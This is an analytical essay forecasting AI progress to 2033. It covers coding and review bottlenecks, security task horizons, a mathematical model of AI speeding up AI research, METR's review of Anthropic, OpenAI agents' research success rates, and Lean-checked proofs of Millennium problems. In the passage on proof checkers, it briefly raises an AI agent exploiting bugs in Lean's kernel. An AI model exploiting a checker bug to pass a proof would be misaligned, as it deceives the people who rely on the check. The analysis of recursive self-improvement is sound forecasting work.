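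This is only a rough model. The 180% is the top of a range, and more activity doesn't necessarily mean faster coding, since developers may write code they later discard or put more into each release. Still, something like it must be happening, and review is the obvious place to look. If pull requests double and reviewers work the same hours, each change gets half as much review time. Reviewers also can't safely approve the work without checking it carefully. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that, in OpenAI's experience, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

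Code can also pass its tests and still not fit into the project. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a brief summary of METR's work, reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, because of poor code quality or broken project conventions. The rejected changes still have some value, since a human contributor would usually revise a rejected change and submit it again, but each round takes up maintainers' time, which a benchmark score doesn't measure.

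Software engineering also includes deciding what to build. By early 2026, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than most people had expected. However, programmers know how to specify both products in great detail. Lee points out that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks, goals change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. In a company, someone has to settle these issues for every project, whereas a benchmark's designers do so before the AI starts.

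So low growth in releases doesn't show that the horizons are wrong. It partly reflects adoption, because companies can reorganise their reviews or let AI do more of them. It also partly reflects limited capability, because a system that wrote cleaner code and asked better questions would need less review. METR has found that researchers can't easily separate the two by timing developers, because many developers now run several agents at once and it is no longer clear how long any one task takes. The best evidence that real work is improving too comes from inside OpenAI, which estimates that agents' success on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled between March and October 2026.

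### Security tasks

AI has improved at computer security about as fast as at software engineering, and estimates of its pace have also been too low. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the security tasks that models can complete. It first estimated that this length doubled every eight months, then revised this to 4.7 months. Newer models have since exceeded that trend too.

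By the end of 2033, the length of these tasks would grow about 1,600-fold if it doubled every eight months, as the institute first estimated, and about 280,000-fold if it doubled every 4.7 months, its second estimate (author's arithmetic). Anyone who planned on the first estimate would therefore expect tasks less than a hundredth as long as the second implies.

Faster progress on security tests probably carries over to real attacks more directly than faster coding does to software releases. An attacker can see at once whether a break-in has worked and doesn't need a maintainer to approve the code. Defenders face the usual delays of software development, because someone has to review and install each fix.

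### A slow path to 2033

AI progress in software engineering could slow if the gains from reinforcement learning run out now, consistent with the slower pace that *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts from 2026 or 2027. If the doubling time returned to seven months immediately, the 50% horizon would rise from 40 hours to about 145 hours by the end of 2027. If investors also held total spending flat from then on, the doubling time would lengthen to about 24 months, based on the long-run relation between compute and horizons, and the horizon would reach roughly 1,200 hours at the end of 2033.

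That is about seven months of one person's work. If the 80% horizon stays five times shorter, it would be about 230 hours, or nearly six weeks. If the security institute's original eight-month trend slowed in the same way, AI could complete security tasks about 19 times longer than today's (all author's arithmetic). So even with slow progress, AI would be able to carry out substantial software projects, provided that someone described them precisely and a program could check the result.

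This path would come about only if reinforcement learning faded without a new method to replace it, spending stopped growing within about a year, and AI's help with AI research was too small to make up the difference. None of this was visible in November 2026, when the reported doubling time was still 3.6 months. Even this path averages one doubling every 17 or 18 months, which is faster than the LEAP panel's medians imply for the years to 2030.

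Progress in software engineering could also slow without any shortage of money or chips, if long projects turn out to be hard to train on. Reinforcement learning needs many tasks with checkable results. Projects that take months are scarcer than tasks that take an hour, and each attempt uses far more computing power before its result can be checked. Fithian's results don't show long tasks becoming disproportionately hard, but only 31 of his 228 tasks take people 8 hours or more. If long projects are hard to train on, the doubling time on METR's new tasks should lengthen over the next few years, even while compute keeps growing at its present rate.

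The slow path for released software depends less on the horizon. If people still review, integrate and plan at their present speed, the gain is limited to about 56% by the rough calculation above, however good AI becomes at coding. This path would require companies to keep people in these roles until 2033, either because AI remains poor at judging code or because nobody wants to be responsible for software that no person has checked.

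## AI systems doing AI research

Most scenarios of very fast progress depend on AI systems speeding up AI research. A better way to train AI can improve every later model, including the models that help with the next round of research. The rapid takeoff in *AI 2027* comes from this loop. Whether a real loop would speed up in the same way depends on how much improved models contribute to research and how quickly new improvements get harder to find.

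### The feedback loop in symbols

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when such a loop would sustain itself. A simplified version needs three relations:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}\propto A^{1-\beta}R^{\lambda},\qquad M\propto A^{\mu},\qquad R\propto M^{\rho}$$

$A$ is the efficiency of the algorithms, $R$ is research effort and $M$ is the capability of the models. $A$ has the same meaning in the compute model of Whitfill and colleagues. In the first relation, research effort improves the algorithms, and $\beta$ sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Better algorithms make the models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. The exponent $\rho$, for example, is the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by 1%. The relations hold the number of researchers and chips fixed to isolate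 this loop.

Putting the second and third relations into the first gives the growth rate of the algorithms:

$$g_A\propto A^{\lambda\rho\mu-\beta}$$

If the exponent is negative, growth slows as the algorithms improve. If it is positive, each improvement makes the next one come faster, without any extra staff or chips. The condition for growth to speed itself up is therefore

$$\kappa=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,\rho\,\mu>1$$

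where $\kappa$ is the strength of the loop.

To estimate it, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in ECI points. They take $\lambda/\beta$ to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They take $\mu$ to be about 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points (author's arithmetic). With these values, the loop sustains itself only if each extra ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual gain has been around 9% per point since coding agents appeared, which makes $\kappa$ about 0.59. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

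The next table shows that case and a stronger one. In both rows, algorithms start out improving at a rate that would triple their efficiency in 12 months, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are set to 1. The figures are the author's calculations.

| Research gain per ECI point | Loop strength | First tripling of efficiency | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (current estimate) | 0.59 | 15 months | 24 months | 38 months |
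| 20% (hypothetical) | 1.3 | 10 months | 7 months | 5 months |

In the second row, the equations reach infinite efficiency after about three years, so they must stop applying before then.

Progress hasn't faded as in the first row because companies keep hiring people and buying chips. A loop below the threshold still multiplies the progress from those additions, in the long run by a factor of $1/(1-\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the loop's strength. A strength of 0.5 would eventually double the pace, and 0.59 would raise it about 2.4-fold (author's derivation). So AI can make a company's progress much faster without setting off a self-sustaining acceleration.

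The current estimate depends heavily on assumptions about algorithmic progress and research effort. Cunningham and colleagues also list a higher estimate of algorithmic progress, at tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still triples each year, the threshold falls to about 7%, which the present gain of 9% already exceeds. But research effort may be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute spent on coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort grew ninefold a year and algorithms still improved threefold, the threshold would rise to 31% (author's arithmetic). Outsiders can't tell which case is right because AI companies don't publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and agents.

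The feedback loop could also weaken as it runs. New ideas need testing, and experiments took about 90% of the compute that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, with final training runs taking the rest. Agents that propose ideas faster than the chips can test them add little. AI may speed up only some parts of the work. If two processes each take half of a model's training compute and AI cuts one of them to almost nothing, the total falls by about half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect such spurts mainly where results are easy to check, so AI research could accelerate together with coding and parts of mathematics while other abilities improve at their old pace.

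### METR's review of Anthropic

METR has come closer than any other outside group to measuring how much AI speeds up AI research inside a company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined Anthropic's internal data on this. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, and spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews, according to thezvi, who quotes the report at length. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

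METR found that progress on Anthropic's own version of the ECI sped up 1.9-fold, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so one year brought about as much progress as two years had before. Infobae reports that METR credits about 80% of the speed-up to AI but considers that share very uncertain. Other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, though METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them.

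The result surprised even specialists such as Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, thezvi notes. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration then under way.

The estimate of 1.9 could be too high. Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, and the company's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. The estimate also relies on models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, whose training ended between July and October. Anthropic's estimate was 1.7 before METR included the newest models. However, METR also points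 to signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months and that the index has at times understated growth in practical impact.

Staff at Anthropic gave far higher numbers. In informal polls in October, those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR rightly treats these answers as very weak evidence. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. According to the abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the developers believed AI had cut their working time by 20%, but AI had raised it by 19%. Those tools are long out of date, but people may be no better now at judging their own speed. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.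 Even a true twelvefold gain for individuals wouldn't make the company 12 times faster, because experiments still have to wait for chips.

METR's finding is consistent with the estimate that the loop is below the threshold. If AI alone has sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7, a loop strength of only about 0.4 would sustain that pace in the simple model (author's arithmetic). The true strength could be higher, because the loop takes years to reach its full effect and coding agents are recent. A loop above the threshold would also double the pace of progress at some point before speeding it up further, so one measurement can't distinguish the two cases. A speed-up that kept growing while staff and compute grew at their usual rates would suggest a loop above the threshold.

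METR found no evidence of a significant obstacle that would stop the acceleration in the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data. But its view of individual bottlenecks changed several times during the review, and it has little confidence in the conclusion. The finding also covers only a small part of the period to 2033.

Readers can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of several bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster, adding to the risks that worry METR. He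 agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much".

### More AI or more money

Faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration, according to an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that Naam summarises in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. The analysis leaves open how much AI contributed.

METR's evidence doesn't rule this out, because it excludes only faster growth in training compute. Anthropic could still have gained from more researchers, more experiments or better data. The two explanations also overlap, because AI agents cost money. At OpenAI, the median researcher used a little over $600 worth of agent time a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, at customer prices. An economist could correctly count the results as a gain from AI or as a gain from spending.

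Spending on agents can't quadruple every two months for long, so the source of any research speedup matters for 2033. A speedup that comes mainly from companies buying more agent time will stop growing when their budgets do, but one that comes from each new model doing better research for the same money can keep growing.

OpenAI's own progress partly supports the cautious reading. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that progress on the company's internal version of the ECI has averaged 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for the frontier since late 2024 is 14 points a year. The periods differ, but OpenAI's pace is only about 17% higher, while a doubling would have meant 28 points a year (author's arithmetic). OpenAI's researchers were also using agents heavily. Part of Anthropic's faster progress is therefore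 probably catching up, and a doubling at one company shouldn't be applied directly to a forecast for the whole frontier.

### What agents complete at OpenAI

OpenAI publishes the most detailed figures on AI in everyday research. It estimates in its report of 18 November 2026 that its agents' unaided success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

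Success varies widely with the kind of work. Three of the figures in the table come from OpenAI's summary of its report, and the other five from accounts of it by TechRadar and the Russian article. Some of the categories overlap.

| Work given to agents | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
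| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

TechRadar gives the communication, analysis and infrastructure figures for August to October.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved, which could account for part of the rise. If agents received only monitoring tasks and code for running finished models, and monitoring grew from a tenth of the tasks to half, average success would rise from 30% to 52% with no improvement in the models (author's arithmetic). In September, OpenAI had reported that technical help and monitoring, both of which agents do well, were among the uses growing most. It also reported then that researchers were delegating longer and more demanding work. Sorting tasks by length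 removes some of the effect of this harder work, but a three-hour task in October may still have been harder than a three-hour task in March. Overall, the changing mix of tasks could make the models' improvement look larger or smaller than it was.

The September report also claimed that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, OpenAI's agents were finishing about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. Both statements can be true because the milestone allows human help, though it gives little indication of how much help the agents need. In the six months before the September report, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

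People still supply most of the ideas. Researchers working on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. But some who work on pre-training, the first stage, had developed ideas for the newer model with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ones. Staff still think they are better than AI at choosing what to investigate and at judging code, data and scientific writing, though one doubted that this advantage would last.

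Benchmark success rates alone can't show how much faster research is going. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that current benchmarks mostly test software engineering and largely leave out choosing research ideas. They suggest that companies also track how researchers spend their time and what share of research spending goes to compute, two measures that most companies don't publish.

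### Minutes or hours

Naam uses these data to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks are badly wrong about real research. He estimates 80% horizons of 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. Projections from the ECI give horizons 33 and 41 times longer, respectively, and the original *AI 2027* curve gives horizons more than 100 times longer than his estimates. He thinks the error is growing because OpenAI's real-work horizon has lengthened slowly since June.

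His argument holds up better at 80% success than at 50%. OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. The calculation below places each success rate at the geometric midpoint of its range (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draws METR's S-shaped curve through the two points. The results are the author's.

| Real research tasks at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
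| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% values are much less certain, because the shortest tasks in the calculation take two hours and the curve has to be extrapolated far below that. The exact match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since he corrects for flawed tasks and uses a different calculation. Still, the pattern helps explain the disagreement, because agents are improving at long tasks almost as fast as on METR's benchmark, but their reliability on short ones is improving slowly.

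Some failures have little to do with a task's length. A researcher may give an unclear instruction, leave out something colleagues would know, or ask for something impossible, and tools may break. If a tenth of all tasks fail for such reasons, the 80% horizon on a curve like METR's drops by more than half, while the 50% horizon drops by less than a quarter. If a fifth fail, no task is short enough for 80% success (author's arithmetic). Naam corrects for ambiguous tasks, unsolvable tasks and tool errors, and finds that his conclusions hardly change. But the size of the correction is uncertain, and the 80% horizon is very sensitive to it.

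The comparison also uses METR's times for newcomers to a project but times for OpenAI's staff, who already know their projects. If the staff are ten times faster, the remaining gap at OpenAI is 3.3-fold, or 1.7 doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is a lag of about seven months, instead of the 20 months implied by the whole gap (author's arithmetic). Ten is the upper end of the estimate, so the true lag is probably between seven and 20 months.

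The success rate an AI agent needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do. When a program can check the result in seconds, a researcher can discard half of the attempts and still save time. More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers run at least four agents at once. An error in an expensive training run can waste weeks of computing before anyone notices it, so even an 80% success rate is too low for decisions of that kind. Naam's figures are a good reason to doubt that AI will soon run research without supervision, but they are weaker evidence against a large speed-up for researchers who supervise it.

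Open-ended work remains the hardest part. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and companies have released stronger models since. The outcome still agrees with reports from OpenAI's staff that agents carry out research more easily than they judge which results are worth having.

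### A slow and a fast path to 2033

On a slow path, the loop stays below the threshold and spending on agents levels off. If both real-work horizons at OpenAI double only every 19 months from October 2026, then by the end of 2033 agents would complete half of the research tasks that take a person about 50 hours, and 80% of those that take about six hours (author's arithmetic). People would still choose the questions and decide which results to trust. Agents would do most of the coding and run most of the experiments, as they are beginning to do now.

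This path would remove the extra acceleration that fast scenarios depend on. It would not by itself slow the other domains much below their present pace, since current trends already include the help AI gives to research. Progress would depend mainly on computing power and money, and AI would do less to make up for a shortage of either.

On a fast path, Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, and near-full automation would be plausible by the end of that year, according to Todd's extrapolation of the company's internal data (quoted by thezvi). OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. If such systems doubled the pace of progress across the whole frontier from the start of 2028, and never sped it up further, the next six years would bring 12 years of progress at the recent rate, or about 175 ECI points instead of 87 (author's arithmetic).

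A self-sustaining acceleration would go much further. If it began in January 2028 with the 20% gain in the first table, the equations would break down by early 2031. Chips would almost certainly limit progress before then, because agents that produce ideas faster need to run more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also stress that fully automating AI research would not guarantee such an acceleration. A company's progress could still slow if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than its models improved.

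The current evidence fully supports neither path. A speed-up at Anthropic is likely, and the 50% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks is growing too fast to fit the slow path. But OpenAI's overall progress has barely accelerated, and agents still do worst where research depends on judgement. A lasting speed-up of 1.3 to 2 times at the frontier, greatest on work that a program can check, would fit these findings better than a runaway loop. A runaway loop is still possible before 2033, because the estimated gain per ECI point is rising and would have to grow by only about two-thirds to reach the threshold for one.

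## Mathematics

Almost nobody expected AI to become as good at mathematics as it did in 2026. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked over 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve what Todd paraphrases as "an unsolved maths problem, like a Millennium problem". The median answer was about 2054. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, offering $1 million for each solution. By the time of the survey, mathematicians had solved only one of them, the Poincaré conjecture.

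LEAP's experts were more optimistic in 2025. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter below 30%. Todd put the chance at only 7% by December 2027, partly because he thought models might be much worse at finding new ideas than at solving hard problems with known answers. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would reach this level, and the critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

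Between September and November 2026, AI systems produced computer-checked proofs for two Millennium problems and for half of a third. That alone doesn't make 60% by 2040 a bad forecast. If the chance is the same every year, 60% by the end of 2040 implies about 6% by September 2026. The same calculation gives 11% for an expert who said 81%, under 3% for one who said 30%, and about 4% for the AI Impacts median. The outcome was therefore about four times as likely under the forecasts of LEAP's optimists as under those of its sceptics (author's arithmetic), though it is only one event.

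Forecasters also underestimated scores on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of problems that might take a doctoral student several days. The median LEAP expert expected a score of 75% by 2030, and the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected 90% or more. Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most forecasts. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

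When Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different versions of the benchmark, because Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems in June 2026. Even if every error had blocked a correct answer, the 5% would have been only about 9% without them, so the corrections explain little of the rise on Tier 4. They could explain more of the rise on the easier tiers, where a score of 40% would have been about 69% (author's arithmetic).

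### What has been proved, checked or only claimed

Most of the evidence for the new results comes from Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a proof for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel checks every step. Versions of the kernel exist in several programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

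Lean can't check whether the code states the theorem people care about. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem says that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version that doesn't exclude zero is false, because $0^3+0^3=0^3$. Lean would still accept that version as a statement, but it wouldn't accept a proof of it.

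The table shows the main claims as they stood in late November 2026.

| Result | Computer check | Check by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis (Levent Alpöge with Claude, 20 November) | Several independent checkers accept the Lean proof | Specialists vetted the statement; nobody has read the whole proof |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI, 8 September) | Lean accepts the proof | Mathematicians believe the result, but the written proof differs from the Lean proof |
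| Existence of Yang–Mills theory (OpenAI, 26 October) | Lean proof of about 1 million lines | Five physicists confirmed that the statement fits the problem |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI, 6 October) | About 45% come with some Lean code | Experts have examined few; OpenAI withdrew three and revised 14 |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, 20 November) | Depends on a numerical certificate not yet released | None reported outside the team |

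The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released 17 million lines of code as his proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. The communities' account shows that people outside the team had reported checking the statement, although Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest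 problems* says nobody had.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u=-\nabla p+\nu\,\Delta u+f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity, $p$ the pressure, $\nu$ the viscosity and $f$ any outside force. The Millennium problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a flow that starts at rest and breaks down under a smooth outside force, although its energy stays finite. This would settle the official problem, which allows such a force, but not whether a flow can break down without one. Alpöge and Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, claim to have shown that it can.

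OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof, but the two don't match. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that one estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function while its closest equivalent in Lean needs five, and that another estimate differs in both its bound and its argument. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. The theorem is not in doubt, but the paper still needs ordinary peer review.

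The 722 manuscripts, which cover 372 problems, are much more uneven. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the withdrawals followed a single sign error. On Xena, Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. In mid-November many of the remaining cases lacked systematic tests, though Buzzard saw no reason to expect them to fail.

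OpenAI claims to have solved half of the Millennium problem on the Yang–Mills equations, which underlie much of particle physics, by proving that the theory exists as sound mathematics. The other half, the mass gap, is still open. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the Lean version of the proof on 10 November, but that the 1,147-page written version remained unpublished. On 26 October, OpenAI also claimed to have proved the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which sets a limit on how fast some algorithms can run. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* says the company released its model's output on both for experts to study.

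Official recognition will take longer. The Clay Institute requires publication in an approved outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance before it considers a prize, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. The institute therefore can't recognise any of the 2026 proofs before late 2028. A forecast for the end of 2027, such as Todd's, would count as a success unless its wording requires the institute's approval.

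### Why progress was so fast

Reliable checking makes it worthwhile to try many times. Suppose a fraction $p$ of a model's attempts are correct, and a checker accepts all of those plus a fraction $q$ of the wrong ones. The share of accepted proofs that are correct is then

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)q}$$

If one proof attempt in a thousand is correct, 3,000 independent attempts have a 95% chance of including a correct proof. But a human referee who misses the error in one of every hundred wrong proofs would accept about ten wrong proofs for every correct one. With a checker that accepts one in a million wrong proofs, 99.9% of the accepted proofs would be correct (author's arithmetic).

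This can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's agents found their Navier–Stokes argument before they produced the Lean version, and more than half of the October manuscripts have no Lean code. Checkable answers probably also helped earlier, during reinforcement learning.

Mathematics also has plenty of open problems, and failed attempts are cheap. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in the summer. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each of these ten results but didn't disclose how many attempts had failed. In October, OpenAI published data on the number of problems attempted. The average result in that release took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Fakti.bg's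 *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

Mathematics also doesn't require waiting for physical experiments. OpenAI started agents on every open Millennium problem at once, then moved most of them to Navier–Stokes after some agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working simultaneously. They finished 88 hours after the first agents started, and the Lean version took another 17 hours.

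The agents also built on decades of human work. Scientific American describes a possible approach to Navier–Stokes that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had worked out over the previous few years. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Lausanne, said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem solved. The Yang–Mills proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, told Mint that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s.

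### What could still slow it

Some of the 2026 results may therefore come from a backlog of problems that people knew how to approach but lacked the time or patience to finish. If so, progress would slow once AI has worked through the backlog. Witten sees no similar groundwork for the mass gap and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". A lack of groundwork seems the most plausible cause of a real slowdown, though guesses like Witten's about other Millennium problems have just proved badly wrong.

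People are already slow to check papers that have no Lean proof. If a specialist needs a week for each of the roughly 400 October manuscripts without Lean code, checking them all would take one person about eight years of work (author's arithmetic). Mathematics has many specialists, but few can judge any particular paper, and OpenAI could release another batch within months.

Formalisation, the translation of a proof into Lean, is becoming much faster. Buzzard has a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, and The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Anthropic's agents did it in 11 days. The result contains 29,511 theorems by Anthropic's count and was too large for Buzzard's own computer to compile, so he borrowed a machine with 96 processor cores.

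Formal statements may remain harder to check than their proofs. Just stating the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, takes more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a computer-checked classification of the finite simple groups that depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked all of those lines carefully. Bastounis and colleagues argue that faithfully translating mathematical prose into code is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't estimate how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong.

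The checkers look like a smaller obstacle. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a burst of bugs that people found in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026 with help from AI models. He responded by writing a checker with a formal proof of its soundness, and the Lean community used it on the Riemann proof. He has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being told to.

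No program can check whether a question is worth answering. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and thought only seven were relevant. People also learn little from proofs they can't follow. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any understanding from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. Alpöge chose the approach for the Riemann proof, but he admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. If people must keep choosing the approach, their poor understanding of recent proofs could delay the next ones. Their understanding will matter less if AI learns to choose the approach itself.

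### A slow path to 2033, and other domains

AI is already better at mathematics than the median LEAP expert expected it to be in 2030. If progress is slow from here, AI would go on solving well-defined problems for which people have already developed most of the methods, but would rarely find a fundamentally new approach. The mass gap, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and the question of whether P equals NP would all still be open at the end of 2033. Mathematicians would choose most of the problems and spend much of their time rewriting AI proofs so that others could learn from them.

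Even if models stopped improving altogether, the cost of each result would fall as long as computing power per dollar kept rising. If it kept rising by 30% a year, a result that cost $2,000 in the summer of 2026 would cost about $300 at the end of 2033 (author's arithmetic). Many more mathematicians could then afford to use AI on their own problems.

The speed of progress in mathematics is a poor guide to domains without a reliable checker. Suppose a reviewer approves every right answer and one in ten wrong ones. If half of a model's answers are right, 91% of the approved ones will be right, which may be good enough for routine work. If only one in a thousand is right, as could happen on a very hard problem, 99% of the approved answers will be wrong (author's arithmetic). Running thousands of agents would then mostly produce a larger number of plausible mistakes, so AI could take on such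 work only once single attempts became much more reliable.

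## Professional work whose results cannot be checked automatically

Most professional work has no automatic checker like Lean. No program can determine whether a marketing plan suits the client or whether a company should hire a particular candidate, and informed people often disagree about both. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend heavily on this work because, under LEAP's definition, a single lagging profession could delay the date by years. The main reason to expect such a lag is how companies train their models.

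### Training with automatic checks

In reinforcement learning with an automatic check, a developer gives the model a task, such as a function to write, and keeps a set of tests hidden. The model makes several attempts, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. A program runs the tests and rewards each attempt with 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. In one common version of the method, the training software then compares each reward with the average for the group:

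$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}r_j$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $n$ is the number of attempts, and $A_i$ is called the advantage. The software adjusts the model to make the word choices in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in the other attempts less likely. It repeats this over very many tasks.

If two of eight attempts pass, each passing attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will have at least one success in only 8% of groups of eight attempts (author's arithmetic). Developers therefore need many tasks of suitable difficulty, which are easier to collect in programming and mathematics than in most professions.

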